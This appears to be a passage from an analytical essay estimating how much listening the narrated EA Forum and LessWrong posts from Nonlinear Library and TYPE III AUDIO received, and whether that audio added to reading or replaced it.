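Suppose half of the 100 commuters find the report relevant, half of those would not have read it, and listening has 80 per cent of the effect of reading. Audio then adds 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × $1,000, or $20,000. This is a fifth of Nonlinear's figure, but still about 20,000 times the roughly $1 it costs to make an episode. At $1,000 a reader, one extra reader for every 1,000 episodes would cover that cost. So if the $1,000 is roughly right, errors in the other numbers would change the size of the library's benefit but hardly affect whether it was worth running. However, Nonlinear made up the $1,000 too, and most forum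 posts contain no request for action.

Nonlinear also argued that a tool that raised readership of the whole EA Forum by 1 per cent would do more than one researcher who raised their own readership by 50 per cent. This is true if the forum's writing as a whole is worth more than 50 times that researcher's, which it must be for most authors.

Nonlinear believed that a small fraction of research has most of the impact. If so, promoting a few outstanding reports could do more good than slightly increasing the readership of everything. Nonlinear argued that it is safer to narrate nearly all reports because nobody can tell in advance which will be outstanding. But the forums' voters and moderators do identify some good work early, and people are most likely to have read those posts already. Audio may therefore add the fewest new readers to the best posts, where each additional reader matters most.

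Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, expects the site's impact to be just as uneven among readers, with much of it coming from a very small number of decision-makers who learn something important. On that view, 10,000 hours of listening could be worth almost nothing or a great deal, depending on who listened.

### Why a download isn't a listener

Most podcast figures start from downloads, which the publisher's server counts when an app requests an episode's sound file. Many apps request every new episode automatically, so the count includes files that nobody plays. *Listen Time Calculation*, from the podcast measurement service OP3, describes downloads as an upper bound on plays, since only the app has data on what somebody heard. OP3 estimates actual listening from eight apps that let people pay podcasters small amounts by the minute, but these listeners are presumably keener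 than most.

Apple gives podcasters more direct evidence by showing them how much of each episode people completed, according to Apple Podcasts' *Analytics*. The data comes from listeners' devices and covers only people who use Apple's app. TYPE III AUDIO also gets detailed data from its web player, but not from other companies' podcast apps.

Download counts are an especially unreliable measure of listening for feeds like the Nonlinear Library, which release so many episodes. In a comment on *New use the Nonlinear Library to listen to the top EA Forum*, one listener described playing the start of each episode and skipping the rest unless the title appealed to them, and complained that the standard introduction made this take two or three times as long. Each skipped episode could still count as a download. One person can also download the same narration twice if it appears in two feeds. In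 November 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz's post "Crime and Punishment #1" appeared in both LessWrong's larger feed and Zvi's own.

TYPE III AUDIO's first quarter shows how much the result depends on guesswork. From October to December 2022 the company released 52 episodes, which lasted 31.5 hours in total and received more than 40,000 downloads. It assumed that an average episode lasted half an hour and that people heard half of the downloaded episodes in full:

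> 40,000 downloads × 0.5 hours × 0.5 = 10,000 listening hours

The assumed average length of half an hour was slightly low, because 31.5 hours divided by 52 is about 36 minutes. Using 36 minutes would have raised the estimate to about 12,100 hours. The company called its other assumption "pretty uncertain", and in September 2023 it cut the estimate to 5,000 hours without giving a reason in the review. The new estimate implies that people played a quarter of what they downloaded if the average length was half an hour, or about a fifth if it was 36 minutes.

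Either share is low compared with general podcast surveys. Nieman Lab's *The download, podcasting’s metric king, gets dethroned* cites an Edison Research finding that 58 per cent of podcast listeners hear between 76 and 100 per cent of what they download. The article rounds this to a "60 percent listen-through rate", which confuses the share of people with the share of audio. If the other 42 per cent hear anything from none to three-quarters of their downloads, the average share heard could be anywhere from 44 to 90 per cent. People may exaggerate in surveys, and a narrated essay may be easier to abandon than a chat show. The company's own revision was larger than the survey would have suggested.

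Estimates of listening time based on running time can be badly wrong for a single episode. On 22 September 2024, the Nonlinear Library (2024) released a 2-hour-50-minute narration of a catalogue of strange tokens, the fragments of text that the language model GPT-2 works with. Much of the post is a list of code names, numbers and symbols. If an analyst assumed that half of the downloads led to a full play, each download would add an average of 85 minutes to the total, but probably few people listened that long.

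### How many hours people listened

The earliest audience was small, with about 15 to 20 listens for each of David Reinstein's first recordings of EA Forum posts in 2021. He didn't think better production was worth much investment until an episode had more than 100. TYPE III AUDIO's episodes in late 2022 averaged about 770 downloads. Even if people played only a fifth of those, its episodes averaged several times as many listens as Reinstein's.

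By the end of September 2023, TYPE III AUDIO estimated that people had spent about 26,000 hours listening to its first year of work. Narrations for four clients accounted for nearly all of those hours.

| Whose writing | Listening hours, October 2022 to September 2023 |
|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 15,000 |
| LessWrong | 5,500 |
| EA Forum | 3,000 |
| AI Safety Fundamentals courses | about 2,000, within three months of release |

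Synthetic narration made up most of the audio but only about 10 per cent of the listening. Roughly 500 hours of synthetic narration had about 2,600 listening hours, or about five per hour of audio. The 119 hours of human narration had about 23,400, or nearly 200 per hour. Part of the gap comes from one client, 80,000 Hours, which released its human recordings on a podcast that already had a large audience. Excluding that client's listening hours, human narration still had at least 70 listening hours per hour of audio.

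The human recordings had been out for up to a year, compared with four months for the synthetic ones. They were also mostly of texts that an editor, a moderator or a course organiser had picked, while the synthetic ones covered everything. The difference in listening therefore doesn't mean that listeners preferred human narrators. TYPE III AUDIO expected that if it narrated all of LessWrong, listening would be "extremely long-tailed", with a few posts getting most of the listens.

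Hartree, Walker and colleagues reported about 400 hours of listening to EA Forum narrations in June 2023 and 300 in July. The software narrated more than 200 posts in June, so the average post got at most two hours of listening. If a typical narration lasted 15 minutes, that is about eight complete plays. By comparison, Nonlinear's example had 100 people hearing one report. Popular posts will have had more plays, and many others none. These figures exclude listeners to the Nonlinear Library, which was also still narrating the forum.

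The forum's podcast feeds had several hundred subscribers at the time. *Data from the 2023 EA Forum user survey* (Sarah, 2024) reports about 4,500 logged-in users a month. July's 300 hours of listening would average four minutes for each of them. If all the listening came from 500 subscribers, they would have averaged 36 minutes each.

A few enthusiasts could account for much of the total. One Nonlinear Library listener expected to get through an extra 10 to 20 hours of content a week, or roughly 45 to 90 hours a month. Three to seven such listeners would make up the EA Forum's 300 hours, so listening hours don't measure how many people a post reached.

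### Compared with reading and interviews

Lightcone counts about 70 million additional visits to LessWrong posts from 2017 to 2024, or roughly 9 million a year. In TYPE III AUDIO's first year, people listened to the site's narrations for 5,500 hours, which equals about two seconds for each of a year's visits. Many visits are short, and some people leave at once, but people must have spent far more time reading than listening. If the average visit lasted one minute, they spent less than 4 per cent as much time listening as reading.

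Lightcone also reports that LessWrong had almost twice as many users in 2025 as in 2024 and around 65 per cent more sessions and page views. Audio would have had to grow just as fast to keep its share.

The charity Animal Advocacy Careers made a more direct comparison before any of these projects existed. In July 2020 it released three career profiles, each as a detailed text, a short text and a recording of the short text. The recordings averaged 6 per cent as many downloads as the short texts. They were hard to find at first, but remained far less popular than the written versions after the charity fixed this.

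Interviews also drew bigger audiences than narrations. In October 2023, 80,000 Hours forecast that people would spend about 300,000 hours on its podcast that year. That forecast is more than ten times TYPE III AUDIO's total for all its clients, which includes some hours from the same podcast.

### Figures since 2023

TYPE III AUDIO grew quickly at the end of its first year. People listened for about 4,000 hours in September 2023, nearly a sixth of the annual total. The company expected people to listen to its synthetic narration for between 20,000 and 200,000 hours over the next two years.

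In December 2024, Hartree (posting as peterhartree) asked EA Forum users to help choose a voice and wrote that "thousands of listening hours are at stake", without saying over what period. At July 2023's rate, the forum would have reached 2,000 hours in about seven months, so his remark is consistent with no growth since then.

Podcast directories are a poor guide to audience size. Pod Engine's *EA Forum Podcast (All audio)* shows six Spotify ratings. In October 2026 LessWrong's smaller feed had 60 ratings on Spotify and 14 on Apple Podcasts in the United States. Pod Engine warns that ratings are not listener counts, and most people never rate a podcast. My Podcast Data's *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)* shows the feed in 96th place on Apple's British technology chart on 5 February 2026, which suggests that it has a real audience but doesn't show how large that audience is.

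The largest audience figure is almost certainly wrong. Pod Engine credits LessWrong's 30+ Karma feed with more than 55 million YouTube views, or about 12,000 for each of its 4,685 episodes, but lists only three Spotify ratings. The same page describes the podcast as one that books guests and lists post authors as those guests, so Pod Engine evidently misclassified it. It may also have matched the feed with someone else's videos.

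### Additional listening and replaced reading

TYPE III AUDIO spent about $320,000 in its first year, or roughly $12 per listening hour. The company considered this good value because many effective altruist projects would pay $1 to $10 for an additional hour of people's attention, and up to $20 for the best material. But its total of 26,000 hours included any listening by people who would otherwise have read the same texts. If that was half the total, each additional hour cost about $25.

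The clearest case of additional listening is the LessWrong subscriber who followed the site only through its podcast and skipped the synthetic episodes. They "lost contact" for months instead of switching to reading, so the human narrations had reached someone who wasn't reading the posts. The subscriber expected to go back to the essays later. If they did, new narrations in a voice they liked would have replaced some of that reading instead of adding to it.

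Another subscriber and the LessWrong user who listens to articles they used to read are easier to classify, because audio was replacing reading for both. The subscriber gave up on a synthetic episode and said they would rather read the article.

Some listeners were already using text-to-speech. Before LessWrong had a podcast, one user listened to the site more often than they read it, through an awkward combination of Google Assistant and another app. The podcast was more convenient for them, but they might have heard the same posts anyway. Enthusiasts like this are likely to be among the first subscribers to a new feed.

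One commenter said the Nonlinear Library had replaced their "more vapid listening", which clearly meant they spent more time on the forums' writing. They commented three months after the launch, so the habit had lasted a while. However, people who had tried the library and lost interest had little reason to come back and comment.

Hartree guessed that the AI Safety Fundamentals recordings were the company's most valuable content per listening hour. They may also have been among the content that added least to what people would have read anyway. While the recordings were new, BlueDot Impact ran a governance course for 350 people, including 60 mid-career policy professionals. Participants had to cover the readings before each discussion, so most would presumably have read whatever they didn't hear, though the recordings may have helped them finish more of the list. The recordings may have added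 more for the public. The podcast ranked first on Apple Podcasts and Spotify for "AI Safety", and someone who found it through that search may never have heard of the course.

The EA Forum's August 2023 survey had 609 valid responses, but the results Sarah published don't separate listeners from readers. Many respondents said they treated the forum as entertainment, often in place of social media or other casual reading and listening. So the alternative to a forum narration may well be a different podcast, as it was for the Nonlinear Library's listener. But it may also be half an hour of browsing the forum, in which case audio adds nothing.

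Course participants and enthusiasts probably did much of the listening that replaced something similar, while commuters and parents probably did much of the additional listening. Nobody has published the proportions.

### Writing that already has an audience

Nonlinear hoped narration would find an audience for reports that only a handful of people would otherwise read. TYPE III AUDIO found that its main difficulty was getting narrations to listeners, and dealt with this mainly by working for clients who already had large audiences. The 80,000 Hours career guide and about five 80,000 Hours articles were listened to more than everything from the other clients combined.

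80,000 Hours had a popular podcast in which to release its recordings, which is a more likely reason for their reach than their subject alone. Animal Advocacy Careers also recorded career advice, and few people played it. The AI Safety Fundamentals readings did much better than the company expected, but they also had a ready audience in the courses.

On the forums, high-karma posts gain the most total listening, because they enter the smaller feeds, while posts below the karma threshold enter none. They may not gain the most in proportion, since most people who follow the site closely have probably already read a post with 300 karma, but not one that just reached the threshold. The case for audio is stronger for old posts. The EA Forum sends its "classic posts" to subscribers who may have joined years after the discussion ended and would otherwise have had to look for the text.

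Each episode's share of attention is also shrinking. LessWrong's smaller feed had 721 episodes by 16 January 2026, after three and a half years, and 1,030 by 5 October. Its pace rose from about one episode every two days to more than one a day because more posts were qualifying. Unless listeners now spend more time on the feed, they must be skipping more episodes. A post that reached the feed in 2023 faced much less competition than one that reaches it now.

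### One week on LessWrong's feed

LessWrong's smaller feed released 11 episodes from 16 to 22 November 2026. They total 3 hours and 26 minutes and range from 59 seconds to nearly 47 minutes, with a median of just under 18 minutes. The table groups them by main subject and shows which groups had images or omitted footnotes.

| Subject | Episodes | Total length | Episodes with images | Footnotes left out |
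|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy, and how to influence AI companies | 4 | 1 h 23 min | 3 | 4 |
| How companies should treat their AI models | 1 | 47 min | 1 | None noted |
| Technical AI safety research | 1 | 25 min | 1 | None noted |
| Personal essays and appeals about AI | 2 | 7 min | 0 | 6 |
| Other subjects | 3 | 43 min | 3 | None noted |

Eight of the episodes are about AI, and they take up almost four-fifths of the time. Only one of the eight is mainly a technical report, although the episode on the treatment of models also discusses experiments. The week consists mostly of arguments about what people should do, which are relatively easy to follow by ear.

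That doesn't show that audio favours essays. The episodes entered the feed through votes or curation by people reading the page. A technical post with enough karma gets narrated whether or not it suits audio. In December 2024, LessWrong's larger feed included the article with 449 uses of mathematical notation.

Essays probably gain more from being in a feed than writing that relies on proofs, because listeners can follow most of an essay but rarely a proof. Comparing completion rates by subject would test this. TYPE III AUDIO's player collects the kind of data needed, but the company hasn't published that breakdown.

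Two of the 11 were link posts. Thomas Larsen and his co-author copied the full text of their proposal into the forum, so listeners missed only the interactive graphs and expandable sections. The other post offered excerpts from a Substack article without its video clips, and the resulting ten-minute episode only previews the article. A link post's whole argument reaches the feed only if its author pastes the full text into the post.

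The footnotes were mostly in the less technical posts. One episode, a personal essay of six and a half minutes, omitted six of them, more than any other. When an author puts asides and qualifications in footnotes, listeners hear a blunter text.

### Prolific authors

A feed that selects posts one at a time has no limit on how many can come from the same person. My Podcast Data lists seven episodes from 15 to 22 October 2025, and three of them were short pieces of life advice by a user called Algon. These made up 43 per cent of the episodes but 13 per cent of the running time (15 of 115 minutes). One post by Eric Neyman about a political donation took 50 minutes.

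The November 2026 sample had no repeated author, so Algon's run was not typical of every week. The subjects had also changed, with only two of the seven October episodes plainly about AI, compared with eight of 11 a year later. Two short periods can't establish a trend, and November 2026 was an eventful month for AI companies.

Authors who post often and at length are more noticeable in the larger feed, which averaged almost five episodes a day between February 2024 and October 2026. "Crime and Punishment #1" runs to more than 80 minutes, about as long as four and a half average episodes from the November week. Mowshowitz's separate feed helps his regular audience, but his posts still appear in the general one. For a subscriber who listens for an hour a day, one such post takes the place of several by other people.

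The benefits to an author build up with each narrated post. Somebody who hears three of Algon's posts in a week is likely to recognise the name on the next one. But a researcher who publishes one long report a year gets one chance to appear in a listener's queue, perhaps on a day when the listener isn't driving and so may not listen.

### Votes and comments

A reader who likes a post can vote for it with one click, but a listener has to open the episode notes, follow the link, log in if necessary and vote. Most listeners will be walking or washing up at the time, and may forget to vote later. As audio grows, karma could therefore understate how much people value posts that are good to listen to.

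Because of the same gap, listeners have little influence over what they hear. Votes decide which posts enter the feeds, so subscribers hear what readers liked. Even if many subscribers skip every post on some subject, the feed will keep including it. A listener who plays an episode two weeks after it reached their app may also find that the author has stopped replying to comments.

This would matter mainly when regular users switch from reading to listening, because people who would never have opened the page weren't going to vote or comment. But many readers don't vote either. About half of the EA Forum's traffic in 2023 came from people who weren't logged in.

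No published figures show that narration has reduced voting or commenting. LessWrong's traffic rose sharply in 2025, two years after it introduced the audio player, so audio has not obviously drawn people away from the site. But much else was happening in AI that year, and traffic might have risen more without audio.

The forums could test whether listening adds to reading or replaces it by withholding the audio of a random half of qualifying posts for a week. If the posts with audio got as much reading time and as many votes and comments as the others, the listening would be mostly additional. Any shortfall would show how much reading the audio had replaced.

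### Why the Nonlinear Library stopped

Nonlinear applied this kind of reasoning to its own project in the Nonlinear Library's closing notice of September 2024. It wrote that, with official channels available, the library "won't have any counterfactual impact", meaning that its listeners could hear the same posts without it.

Nonlinear's library had published thousands of episodes, including 2,558 on its EA Forum feed by about March 2024, and was still releasing several a day in its final week. Nonlinear had always argued that audio was valuable because it reached people whom the text didn't. Once an official feed narrated the same posts, with links and better scripts, even a large number of downloads was no longer evidence that a Nonlinear episode had reached people who would otherwise have missed the post.

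By that standard, Nonlinear could have stopped earlier. Both forums had offered their own synthetic narrations since the summer of 2023, so the projects overlapped for more than a year. Some of the hours TYPE III AUDIO counted that summer must have come from people who already listened to the Nonlinear Library. For them, the value of the official feeds was a better recording of posts they would have heard anyway.

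The replacement was incomplete because the library had included Alignment Forum posts regardless of karma. A low-scoring technical post there still gets an audio player on its LessWrong page, but it won't appear in either of LessWrong's main podcast feeds unless a moderator curates it.
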